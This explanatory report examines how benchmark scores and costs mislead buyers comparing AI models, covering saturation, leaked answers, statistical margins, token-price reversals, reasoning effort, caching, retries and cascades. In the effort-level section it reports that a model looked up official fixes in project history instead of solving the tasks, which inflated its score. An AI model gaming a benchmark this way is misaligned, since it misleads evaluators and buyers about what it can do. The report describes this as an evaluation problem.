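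An average can also hide tasks on which a cheaper model is about as good. GPT-6.2 Sol's list price is a quarter of GPT-6.2 Astra's, and its overall score is five points lower. On a test of planning and acting in the physical world, Sol scored 78 and Astra 79. Sol's hallucination rate, which measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know a fact, was slightly lower, at 55 percent compared with Astra's 59. However, Astra did better on a test of building interactive 3D experiences, scoring 1,318 to Sol's 1,259 based on human graders' ratings.

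Sometimes the overall leader isn't the best choice for a common use. When Lee compared GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1, Astra led 166 to 164 on Epoch's overall index and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it trailed 164 to 167 in software engineering. A company choosing a model for programming by overall score alone would have picked the weaker of the two for that work.

### Ceilings, broken tasks and leaked answers

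As models approach a perfect score on a benchmark, the gaps between their scores shrink even if their abilities haven't converged. Evaluators call such a benchmark saturated. Saturation may partly explain the near-tie between Sol and Astra on the robotics test, since Artificial Analysis says that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models can now do most of the test's basic tasks and that it is adding harder ones.

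Saturation also affects benchmarks designed to last. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its enlarged task set had relatively few tasks the newest models couldn't do, and by May it warned that its measurements of horizons above 16 hours were unreliable on that set. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes Terminal-Bench 4.0 as saturated. That benchmark still has 10 percent of the weight in the Intelligence Index, and this portion may do little to separate the top model from those just below it.

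Broken tasks can lower the highest score a model can reach. Suppose 10 of the 100 tasks that A and B attempted had wrong reference answers, and A solved every other task. B would still have 80 percent of A's score, but it would have failed 20 percent of the solvable tasks while A failed none. This problem is common enough that Epoch reviews benchmarks for flaws. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that of eight recent reviews, one found the benchmark sound, three found it flawed, and four had too little information to reach a verdict.

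Leaked answers have the opposite effect and make a model look better than it is. Suppose B learned the answers to a fifth of the tasks during training and can solve 65 percent of the others. Its score is then:

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 65% = 72%

B would solve only 65 percent of new tasks. If A's score was not inflated, B would solve 72 percent as many new tasks as A, not 80, and the break-even price of an error would fall from $5 to $3.60. The same thing could just as easily have inflated A's score.

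Artificial Analysis keeps some of its tests private to make leaks less likely, and these tests account for 60 percent of the weight in the index. Developers can still train on similar questions.

### How much of a gap could be luck

Even with perfect tasks, a benchmark contains only a sample of the work a model might do, and a different sample would give different scores. Suppose A and B each attempted the same 300 tasks once, and A solved 270 and B solved 216. If we treat the two results as independent, the standard error of the difference is:

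√(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 300 + 0.72 × 0.28 ÷ 300) = 0.031, or 3.1 points

A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction:

18 ± 1.96 × 3.1 = 18 ± 6.1 points

The real gap is therefore probably between about 12 and 24 points. A similar calculation puts B's score at between 74 and 87 percent of A's. The break-even price of an error, which is 90 cents divided by the gap, could be from $3.73 to $7.57. A is almost certainly better than B, but 300 tasks are too few to measure the gap precisely.

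Comparing the models task by task can narrow the interval, because both attempted the same easy and difficult tasks. If B solved nothing that A failed, the margin of error shrinks from 6.1 points to 4.3. Publishing the results for every task therefore gives readers more information than publishing only the two scores.

Smaller gaps are much harder to confirm. If two models scored 85 and 82 percent on those 300 tasks, the interval for the difference would run from about −3 to 9 points, so the lower-scoring model could be the better one. Reducing the margin of error to 3 points would take nearly 1,200 tasks.

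Running the same tasks repeatedly doesn't fully solve the problem. Artificial Analysis runs each of the 40 physics problems in one part of its index five times, which gives 200 results. The repeats reduce the effect of luck in individual attempts on the score. But if the model always solves some problems and never solves others, there are still only 40 independent pieces of evidence.

*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) reports scores for two real models in almost exactly the same ratio as A and B. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6 percent of 56 simulated workdays (39 days), and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 55.4 percent (31 days), which is 80 percent of the top score. Without a day-by-day comparison, the margin of error on the 14-point gap is about 18 points in each direction, so the two models may be equally good at this work.

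### Whether near-top models fail at important work

Wong's results are much clearer for the lower-ranked models. Each workday lasts nine hours and involves nine business systems and 15 simulated colleagues. A model solves the day only if it completes all its responsibilities and takes no prohibited action. Thirteen of the 18 models solved fewer than 20 percent of the days, which puts them much too far behind the leader for luck to explain the gap.

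These models may still have done more than 20 percent of the work. If a day consisted of ten independent duties, a model that completed each one 85 percent of the time would solve about 20 percent of days, and a model that completed each one 96.4 percent of the time would solve about 69 percent. The weaker models may therefore have been nearly as good at each duty. But for a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised, the success rate for the whole day is what matters.

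Freelance work shows a similar pattern. In the Remote Labor Index, agents attempt 240 real freelance projects, such as architectural designs and animated videos, and human reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept the results. The projects took human professionals a median of 11.5 hours. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reported in July that Claude Fable 5 had produced acceptable work on 16.1 percent of the projects and Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3 percent. Opus 4.8's score on the Intelligence Index was 93 percent of Fable 5's at the time, but its success rate on these projects was only 52 percent of Fable 5's.

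Part of that difference may have come from spending, since the limit per project was $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. Fable 5 also attempted only 218 of the projects, but even if it had failed all the rest, its rate would have been 14.6 percent, still well ahead.

GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, produced a similar contrast. It has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and law. Kan and colleagues report that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3 percent and Gemini 4 Carbon 10.9 percent. Carbon's score was 56 percent of Astra's on GDPx, compared with 97 percent on the Intelligence Index.

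SemiAnalysis chose fields in which it expects the most capable models to be most valuable, so these results are weak evidence about ordinary work. Kan and colleagues acknowledge that Claude Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks. With 206 tasks, the 8.4-point lead is only slightly larger than the margin of error.

A stronger model can be worth a lot even when a person does part of the work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a model-training program. METR randomly assigned them to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour performance after about 4.4 hours. If an hour of a researcher's time costs $50, the 3.6 hours saved are worth $180, which could cover a considerable difference in token costs. The pilot was small and tested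 only one task, so the saving could be quite different for other research.

There is also good evidence that a higher score sometimes gains the buyer very little. Epoch gave six models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. The work on every task would still have needed revision or been unacceptable if a human employee had submitted it. Hong tested newer models in November, and none of the six met the standard expected of a human employee either (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

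If a person has to correct either model's work, the top model is worth only the correction time it saves. It is worth even less when a cheaper model is good enough. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. For a job like that, a buyer has no reason to pay more for a higher-scoring model if a cheaper one produces acceptable charts.

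In software development, a large gain in a partial score can be worth little. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) gave models 101 programming assignments in simulated companies, where they had to get the requirements from colleagues and workplace records. The two leading models passed about 63 percent of the tests for the required changes but completed fewer than 8 percent of the assignments. When GPT-6 Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, received the full requirements at the start, their test pass rate rose by about 16 percentage points, nearly the gap between A and B, but the number of assignments they completed did not increase.

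## What the cost figure includes and leaves out

The costs of A and B are as open to interpretation as their scores. B costs a tenth as much as A per attempt, but the ratio depends on what the evaluator counts:

| Measure | A | B | A's cost as a multiple of B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price per million output tokens | $50 | $2.50 | 20 |
| Cost per attempt | $1.00 | $0.10 | 10 |
| Cost per correct answer | $1.11 | $0.14 | 8 |
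| Cost of finished work | $3.05 | $3.95 | 0.8 |

B loses half its price advantage between the first two rows because it uses twice as many tokens as A. The last row adds 5 cents of tool fees and $1 of checking (two minutes at $30 an hour) to each attempt, plus $10 for a person to spend 20 minutes redoing each task the model fails. B then costs more than A, because people's time is much more expensive than tokens and B requires more of that time. If redoing a task took five minutes, B would be cheaper again, at $1.85 against $2.30 for A.

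A buyer can look up the list price without running the model. The cost of finished work is closest to what the buyer actually pays, but it varies between workplaces.

### When a lower token price costs more

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, give an example from the AIME mathematics contest. The question asks for a probability in a lottery where players pick four numbers out of ten. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved it in much the same way, and both got the right answer:

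| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million output tokens | $14 | $3 |
| Hidden reasoning tokens | 461 | 11,749 |
| Visible answer tokens | 562 | 586 |
| Cost of the output | 1.4 cents | 3.7 cents |

Gemini 3 Flash's output price was about a fifth of GPT-5.2's, but it wrote 12 times as many tokens, so its answer cost about 2.6 times as much.

Chen and colleagues ran eight models on nine sets of tasks and compared every pair of models on each set. In 55 of the 252 comparisons (22 percent), the model with the lower list price (input plus output price) cost more to run. Over all nine sets, Gemini 3 Flash cost $643 and GPT-5.2 cost $527, although Gemini 3 Flash has the lower list price. In May, they published a revision with 12 sets of tasks, including some for agents, in which the model with the lower list price cost more in 32 percent of comparisons.

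Hidden reasoning caused most of the reversals in the original study. When Chen and colleagues left out its cost, the average number of reversals fell from 6.1 per set to 1.8. They ran each model with full reasoning, so a user who lowers the reasoning effort might find a different order. In other tests, *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that hidden reasoning made up a median of 94.7 percent of the cost in runs that used it.

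Which model costs less can also depend on the task. Claude Opus 4.6 cost more than GPT-5.2 on the AIME problems ($9.45 against $6.19) but less on short factual questions ($41.20 against $68.70). Zellinger and Thomson found that models write more on harder questions, whether or not they use hidden reasoning, so a cost measured on an easy benchmark probably underestimates the cost of harder work.

The same text can take more tokens for one model than for another because developers use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. *Switchcraft* (2026) compares two small models, Qwen-3.5-9B and GPT-5-nano, which both cost 5 cents per million input tokens. Qwen has the lower output price, but it cost 29 percent more per query because its tokenizer produced about twice as many input tokens and it also generated more output.

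### One model at several prices

A model with adjustable reasoning effort appears on a cost chart as several points, one for each setting. Huang, Chew and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Scalable Test Coverage Evaluation*, had models judge how completely 100 sets of software tests covered their requirements. They measured error as the average distance, in percentage points, between the model's rating and one from expert engineers. The costs are per 1,000 evaluations:

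| Effort | GPT-5 error | GPT-5 cost | GPT-5 Nano error | GPT-5 Nano cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.7 | $23.57 | 9.7 | $0.74 |
| Medium | 6.6 | $46.62 | 14.4 | $2.11 |
| High | 6.2 | $78.96 | 17.0 | $4.66 |

GPT-5 became more accurate as its effort and cost rose, so none of its settings beats another on both accuracy and cost. GPT-5 Nano became less accurate, so its low setting beats the other two on both. An evaluator who tested GPT-5 Nano only at high effort would see much lower accuracy at six times the cost of low effort. The older GPT-4o Mini, which has no effort setting in the study, had an error of 6.1 at a cost of $1.01. That error is too close to GPT-5's best result to call GPT-4o Mini more accurate, but GPT-5's result cost 78 times as much.

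Agents cost more at higher effort because they take more steps and think longer at each one. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared costs on tasks that a model solved at every effort level, where extra effort gained nothing. On the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6-sol's average cost on these tasks rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at xhigh. The average number of calls to the model rose from 14.7 to 28.4, and the model reread the growing record of its work at each call. The largest cost increase for any model in the study was 42-fold.

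Turning reasoning off can raise the cost. On tasks that the smaller GPT-5.6-luna solved at every reasoning level, it needed 21.5 calls without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, so turning reasoning off cost more than four times as much.

A higher effort level doesn't guarantee a better score. On Terminal-Bench, where agents work at a computer's command line, GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at xhigh. Sun and colleagues ran each agent task only once per level, so the drop could be due to chance.

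Some of the improvement at high effort may also come from finding answers instead of working them out. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, the project's history can contain the official fix. GPT-5.6-sol read it on 16 percent of tasks at low effort and 75 percent at xhigh. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score at xhigh fell from 77 to 59 percent. The cost increase from $0.27 to $1.24 was measured on the original version, so some of the extra spending may have gone toward looking up answers.

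Comparing models at their default settings isn't necessarily fair, because the defaults differ. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) reports that when the user doesn't choose an effort level, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models use medium and Claude Fable 5 uses high. At these defaults, GPT-5.6 Terra solved 28 of the 30 AIME problems for 2026 at 2.3 cents each, and Fable 5 solved all 30 at 21.6 cents each. Terra achieved 93 percent of Fable 5's score for 11 percent of the cost, but its lower effort setting may explain part of the saving.

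The average cost for Fable 5 is also uncertain. One of its 30 calls cost $1.99, nearly a third of the total, while the median call cost about 10 cents. Moon's 95 percent confidence interval for the average runs from 11 to 37 cents.

### Caching, batches and providers

Agents reread the same text at every step. Providers can cache that text, meaning they store the results of processing it, and charge less when the model reads it again. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the bill for programming agents at the list prices of Moonshot's Kimi K3 model. At low effort, cached input made up 90 percent of the tokens but only 27 percent of the bill. Output made up less than 4 percent of the tokens but 54 percent of the bill.

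Those shares imply that a cached token cost about a tenth as much as a fresh one. Without the discount, the same work would have cost about 3.4 times as much.

Caching could also change the comparison on the EEG benchmark, where Wu and colleagues priced all input at the full rate. If both providers had cached 90 percent of the input and charged a tenth of the normal price for the cached part, GPT-5.6-sol's run would have cost about $200 instead of $724, and MiniMax-M3's about $27 instead of $94. MiniMax-M3 would still have cost about 14 percent as much as GPT-5.6-sol, but the difference per item would have fallen from 59 cents to 16, and the break-even price of an error from about $6 to $1.60. If only GPT-5.6-sol's provider had offered caching, MiniMax-M3 would have cost 47 percent as much.

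The share of the bill spent on cached text varies widely. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) cites a study of agents in which it was about 60 percent, far above the figure for Kimi K3 at low effort.

Providers may also give a batch discount to customers who can wait for their results. If A's provider halved its price for batch jobs and B's provider offered no discount, A would cost five times as much as B instead of ten. This would be a fair comparison for a company analysing old documents overnight, but not for one answering customers live.

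The choice of provider matters most for open-weight models, because any company can host them and set its own price. Hosts may also differ in whether they offer caching. A point on a cost chart therefore shows an open-weight model's price from one host, and a buyer may find a better deal elsewhere.

### Retries, tools and people

Some attempts fail before anyone can judge whether the answer is right. The models in Huang and colleagues' study had to return their ratings in a format that a program could read. GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, managed this on the first try only 85.4 percent of the time at high effort. Huang and colleagues account for the retries with this formula:

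adjusted cost = cost per evaluation ÷ share of first attempts that are usable

The model's cost rose from $0.53 to $0.63 per 1,000 evaluations, a reported increase of 18.1 percent. The average success rate alone would account for a 17 percent increase, and the rest probably comes from variation between the five runs.

Even with retries included, GPT-OSS 20B cost less than a hundredth as much as GPT-5 at high effort. But the retries fixed only the format of its ratings, which were still off by an average of 18.8 points, three times GPT-5's error. A program that checks only the format would accept these ratings.

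Unusable output can waste much more than this. Fronset's *Price per Task Doesn't Predict LLM Quality or Real Cost* reports that 54.8 percent of spending on generating promotional campaigns went to output that a program couldn't read. The usable results therefore cost 2.2 times as much as the price per run suggests. For report summaries, the wasted share was 5.4 percent. Fronset sells a service that picks models for its customers, so it has an interest in showing that headline prices mislead. It also doesn't report which models failed.

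Tools also add to an agent's costs. The model has to read a description of each tool and every result it returns, and some tools charge fees. Liu and Li point out that token counts don't reflect the damage an agent can do. A very short command can delete a customer's data, perhaps permanently. They therefore record risk separately from money and resources. In the formula for average loss, this kind of damage belongs in the price of error.

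An evaluator can also measure how many minutes people spend waiting for the model, checking its answers and redoing bad ones, and let buyers put a price on that time.

### What providers charge and what they pay

All these figures describe what the buyer pays. The provider may spend much less than that and keep a margin, or spend more and subsidise the buyer. Developers rarely publish the cost of running a particular model, but some financial information about whole companies became public in 2026.

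Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing gives the best evidence. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on computing, so its revenue was 2.08 times its computing costs. The ratio had been about 0.7 in the last quarter of 2025. According to the research firm Sacra, it fell to 1.72 in the third quarter of 2026, and Anthropic blamed the fall mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing capacity.

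If Anthropic had used all that computing to serve customers, a ratio of 2.08 would mean that 52 cents of every dollar remained after computing costs. But Sacra points out that the computing costs include other uses, so the ratio doesn't give a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers). Before the filing became public, PitchBook (2026), which also does research for investors, estimated a gross margin of about 44 percent for the second quarter. The title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* gives a margin almost twice as high. The two margins are probably based on different costs.

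The range matters for judging whether B is a technical achievement. At a margin of 44 percent, A's $1.00 attempt would cost its provider 56 cents, and at 85 percent it would cost 15 cents. If B's provider kept only 10 percent, B's 10-cent attempt would cost 9 cents. Running A would then cost 1.7 to 6 times as much as running B, although buyers pay ten times as much. A company-wide average margin doesn't show where a particular model falls in that range.

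A company can report a large loss without selling tokens below cost. Anthropic recorded a loss of $80 billion for the first half of 2026, mostly because its convertible notes, debt that can turn into shares, had risen in value. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the company profitable because it had $3.9 billion in positive cash flow in those six months.

OpenAI's losses are harder to interpret. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, used audited accounts to report a loss of about $38.5 billion for 2025. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) gives a loss of $21 billion, which matches $34 billion of spending minus $13 billion of revenue. The larger figure therefore probably includes items outside normal operations. Neither loss shows what OpenAI earned or lost on a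 typical request, because OpenAI's spending also covers research and training new models.

The evidence for subsidy is stronger for subscriptions. TechSpot's *A $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost OpenAI $14,000* (2026) reports a SemiAnalysis estimate for a customer who uses everything the plan allows. The $14,000 is 70 times the subscription price. Most subscribers probably use much less, so OpenAI may still make money on the average one. But an evaluator who ran a benchmark through a subscription could report a cost far below what a company would pay at list prices.

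Providers can also have good reasons to sell cheaply for a while. A launch discount may attract customers who stay after it ends. Tully reports that Anthropic has signed computing contracts worth $630 billion and can't cancel 70 percent of them by value. When a company has to pay for computers whether or not it uses them, handling an extra request on idle ones costs it little, so it may gain by charging less than that request's full share of the bill.

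Competition can also lower prices. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that reasoning models went from costing 83 times as much per token as other models to about half as much within two quarters, and attributes the change to the arrival of DeepSeek-R1.

Price changes like these can immediately change which models are on a Pareto frontier, even if the models themselves stay the same. Model F, which solves 70 percent of tasks at 40 cents, is off the frontier because B is better and cheaper. If F's provider cut the price to 8 cents, F would be on it. If A's provider cut its price to 10 cents, A would dominate B. The frontier would change back if the discounts ended.

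### Parameters, operations, time and energy

Researchers who want a measure that doesn't move with prices can count a model's parameters, the arithmetic operations it performs, the time it takes or the energy it uses. These measures can also disagree. Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021), in *The Efficiency Misnomer*, showed this with several kinds of models, including one that cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a sequence. They compared versions with different patch sizes:

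| Patch size (pixels) | Parameters (millions) | Operations per image (billions) | Time per image (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 86.5 | 78.54 | 7.17 |
| 16 × 16 | 86.6 | 17.63 | 1.30 |
| 64 × 64 | 95.3 | 0.93 | 0.11 |

The version with the largest patches has the most parameters but performs only about 1/84 as many operations as the version with the smallest, because it has far fewer patches to process. Ranking the three versions by parameters gives the reverse of their order by operations or time.

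The choice of measure can also decide which models are on the frontier. When Dehghani and colleagues compared families of image classifiers, EfficientNets were on the frontier for accuracy against number of parameters or operations, but Swin Transformers came out ahead for accuracy against speed. The number of operations is a poor guide to speed because a computer can do some operations at the same time but has to do others one after another.

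Language models that reason at length give parameter counts another way to mislead. In *OckBench* (2025), Qwen3.5-9B averaged 116,200 tokens per problem and got 21.5 percent right. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B averaged 26,200 tokens and got 67.5 percent right. A common rule of thumb is that generating a token takes about two operations for each parameter the model uses. The larger model uses only 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters for each token, so the smaller one performed about 2.3 times as many operations per problem:

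(9 billion × 116,200) ÷ (17 billion × 26,200) = 2.3

Time can mean latency, which is how long one user waits, or throughput, which is how much work the system completes in a given period. A system that processes 100 requests together in one second has a throughput of 100 per second, but each user still waits the full second. Users care more about latency, while providers also care about throughput because it determines how many computers they need.

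Energy is closer to a physical measure, but it depends on a similar choice. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) studied models small enough to run on a personal computer. Its main measure divides average accuracy by average power. Power, in watts, is the rate at which a device uses energy. The energy used for a whole answer, in joules, is power multiplied by time. A chip that draws 100 watts for ten seconds uses 1,000 joules, while one that draws 200 watts for two seconds uses 400. At equal accuracy, the faster chip scores half as high per watt but 2.5 times as high per joule.

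Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that accuracy per watt improved 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025, while accuracy per joule improved 18-fold. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 to both. Better hardware contributed a factor of 1.7 to accuracy per watt and 5.9 to accuracy per joule. The per-joule gain is larger because newer chips also finish sooner. Accuracy per joule is more useful for estimating an electricity bill, while accuracy per watt is more useful for a laptop that can't draw much power at once.

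The energy measurements cover only the chips that run the model, not the rest of the computer. The software used to read power can be off by 10 to 15 percent. The main tests also ran one question at a time, whereas large providers process many together, so the results are a poor guide to the energy a commercial model uses per request.

Dehghani and colleagues also warned against claiming that one method performs almost as well as another at a much lower training cost. The more expensive method may never have been tuned to save money, and with some adjustment it might perform better and cost less to train. The same caution applies to the cost of running A and B. If A had an effort setting that cut its cost to 10 cents, it might still solve more than 72 percent of the tasks. Evaluators should try A's cheaper settings before concluding that B offers a better trade-off.

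### What a benchmark report has to state

Moon argues that a buyer purchases a dated contract covering the settings and terms of service as well as the model. In his own test, he asked Claude Sonnet 5 to solve the AIME problems, once with high effort requested explicitly and once with no effort specified. Anthropic's documentation gave high as the default, so the two requests should have been equivalent. But the explicit request cost 8.0 cents per call and the other 7.0 cents, with no detectable difference in accuracy. The cause is unclear, though the fixed order of the requests may have contributed.

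To let others reproduce a cost figure, a report needs to give:

- the exact version of the model, the provider and the date of the run
- the reasoning effort, or the fact that the evaluator left it unset
- the prompts, the tools and the software around the model
- the limit on output tokens
- the average number of fresh input, cached input and output tokens per task, with hidden reasoning included in the output
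- the price for each kind of token, any batch or launch discount, and any tool fees
- the number of runs, how much the cost varied between them, and whether the total includes failed calls and retries

A limit on output tokens can affect both the cost and the score. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro was about as accurate as o4-mini but used 2.3 times as many tokens. It was usually right when it finished, but it often reached the limit first. A higher limit would probably have improved its score and raised its cost.

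Token counts are especially useful because readers can apply new prices to them. With only a total in dollars, they can't update the cost after a price cut or work out what it would be with caching. Reports also need to label which prices are estimates, because a small difference between an estimate and a measured cost may mean nothing. Fronset marks some of its figures as estimates.

Even with all this information, a second run won't cost exactly the same. Chen and colleagues sent identical questions to the same model several times, and the amount of hidden reasoning varied by a factor of up to 9.7. Averaging over many questions removes much of this variation, so a cost per task from a large benchmark is more reliable than one from a handful of expensive tasks.

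## Whether cheap models used repeatedly or together can replace a stronger one

B costs a tenth as much as A per attempt, so a buyer could run it several times on the same task, or use it for most tasks and call A only for the rest. If either approach matched A's results for less money, few buyers would have reason to send all their work to A.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose the buyer has a perfect check, which accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one, and that each of B's attempts has a 72 percent chance of success regardless of earlier results. B then fails twice in a row 7.8 percent of the time (0.28²), so it succeeds within two attempts 92 percent of the time. Two attempts cost 20 cents, but the average cost per task is about 13 cents because most tasks need only one. A solves 90 percent of the tasks at $1.00 each, so B solves more tasks for less money.

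The best-known evidence for this approach comes from Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*. They gave models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, the open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 percent with one attempt and 56 percent with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43 percent. Even five attempts were enough to beat two stronger models running in the same software:

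| Model | Attempts per bug | Bugs solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

These figures count a bug as solved if any attempt passed the benchmark's own tests. A developer with a new bug may have no test that recognises the right fix. Even with good tests, repetition has limits. Models from the Pythia family solved none of the competitive programming problems in CodeContests in 10,000 attempts. When Brown and colleagues gave a small and a large Llama 3 model the same amount of computing, the small one solved more of the MATH problems, but the large one almost always did better on CodeContests.

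### Checks that accept wrong answers

Now suppose the check still accepts every correct answer but also accepts half of the wrong ones. On each attempt, B has a 72 percent chance of giving a correct answer that passes and a 14 percent chance of giving a wrong answer that passes. The buyer keeps the first answer that passes, so the share of those answers that are correct is:

0.72 ÷ (0.72 + 0.28 × 0.5) = 84 percent

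More attempts can't raise B's accuracy above this ceiling, because once a wrong answer has passed, the buyer stops trying.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a more general formula. Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct, t the share of correct answers that the check accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The chance that an attempt passes is s = t × p + f × (1 − p), and after up to N attempts:

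chance of ending with a correct answer = (t × p ÷ s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, so the first factor is the ceiling. B gets 72 percent with one attempt, 82 percent with two and 83.5 percent with three, so almost all the benefit comes from the second attempt. To match A's 90 percent, B would need a check that accepts fewer than 29 percent of wrong answers. Retrying also helps A, whose ceiling is 95 percent with the check that accepts half of wrong answers.

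A check that rejects correct answers does the most harm when there are few attempts. Iyengar reports that when a language model checked a coding agent's only attempt at each bug, the share of bugs fixed fell from 32.5 to 25.1 percent, because the agent had no second attempt to replace a correct fix that the check rejected.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models retry HumanEval problems until their code passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, then checked that code with a much larger set of tests. Code from weaker models was more likely to pass the first tests and fail the second. Even with an unlimited budget for retries, several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o. This limits the retry strategies that did so well in Kapoor and colleagues' earlier experiments, which used only the ordinary tests.

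They also gave each correct solution one point and subtracted points for each wrong solution that passed. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even when computing was free, because problems that take many attempts tend to be hard, and a passing solution to a hard problem is more likely to be wrong. When the penalty was high, the best number for some weak models was zero.

Iyengar found that the ordinary HumanEval tests caught a weak model's errors more often than a strong one's, accepting 1.5 percent of wrong solutions from Vicuna-7B and 31 percent of those from GPT-4o. But a weak model produces many more wrong solutions, so its passing solutions can still be less reliable. If a model is right 5 percent of the time and the tests accept 1.5 percent of its errors, 78 percent of its passing solutions are correct. If a model is right 85 percent of the time and the tests accept 31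 percent of its errors, the figure is 95 percent. A buyer who switches models therefore has to measure again how well the check works.

For many tasks, the only cheap way to check an answer is to ask another language model, and asking several doesn't always help. A third of the wrong answers that Iyengar examined on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Taking the majority of nine judgments instead of a single one raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7 to 53.4 percent, and the final results hardly changed. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, the extra judgments added 4.8 points when the model had 64 attempts, but that gain has to be weighed against the price of eight more judgments per answer.

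Most of the benefit of repeated attempts disappears without a reliable way to identify correct answers. Brown and colleagues found that increasing the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 raised one model's coverage of MATH, the share of problems it solved at least once, from 82.9 to 98.4 percent. Accuracy rose by less than one percentage point when they chose the final answer by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers.

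### Problems that retries don't solve

The calculation for B also assumed that every attempt has the same chance of success. Suppose instead that B can never solve 15 of the 100 tasks and has an 85 percent chance on each of the others. It still scores 72 percent with a single attempt. But even with a perfect check, two attempts raise its score only to 83 percent, and no number of attempts can raise it above 85 percent.

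Some problems are also much harder than others for real models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average MATH problem 27 percent of the time, according to Iyengar. If every problem were equally hard, the model would solve 96 percent of them within ten attempts. The actual figure is 61 percent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

Adding a second cheap model helps less than it would if their failures were unrelated, because cheap models tend to fail on the same problems. On 38 of those 128 problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and another small model, Gemma-7B, each succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. Mixing them would have added about 5 points if their failures were unrelated, but it added only 1.6. Larger groups also leave some problems unsolved. All 175 systems that developers had submitted to SWE-bench Verified failed on the same 26 of its 500 bugs, though some of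 those tasks may be faulty.

The choice between many cheap attempts and a few expensive ones therefore depends on the tasks, how answers are checked, and the budget. Iyengar suggests running a small pilot on tasks with known answers, then using the formula to plan the rest. This method came within 0.8 points of the best possible plan in every setting tested. Always using the strongest model lost about 12 points on MATH, where the smaller budgets didn't cover even one of its answers, but only about one point on CodeContests. Most of the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact numbers may not apply to current ones.

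### Cascades

Instead of retrying with the same cheap model, a buyer can use a cascade, which passes doubtful cases to a stronger one. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *FrugalGPT*, built an influential early example. One of its tasks was to read a news headline and say which way the price of gold was moving:

1. GPT-J, a very cheap model, answers first.
2. A small model trained on headlines with known answers scores the reliability of GPT-J's answer from 0 to 1. If the score is above 0.96, the user gets that answer.
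3. Otherwise a second cheap model, J1-L, answers, and the user gets its answer if the score is above 0.37.
4. GPT-4 answers the remaining headlines.

The cascade cost 80 percent less than sending everything to GPT-4 and was 1.5 percent more accurate. It could beat GPT-4 because the cheap models were sometimes right when GPT-4 was wrong. The largest saving while matching GPT-4's accuracy was 98 percent. But the experiments covered only three datasets, and the cascade was trained on labelled examples from each.

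With A and B, the average cost of a cascade is:

$0.10 + (share of B's answers that the check rejects) × $1.00

The cascade costs less than always using A if the check accepts more than 10 percent of B's answers, because B's price is 10 percent of A's. With a perfect check, 28 percent of tasks go on to A, and the average cost is 38 cents per task.

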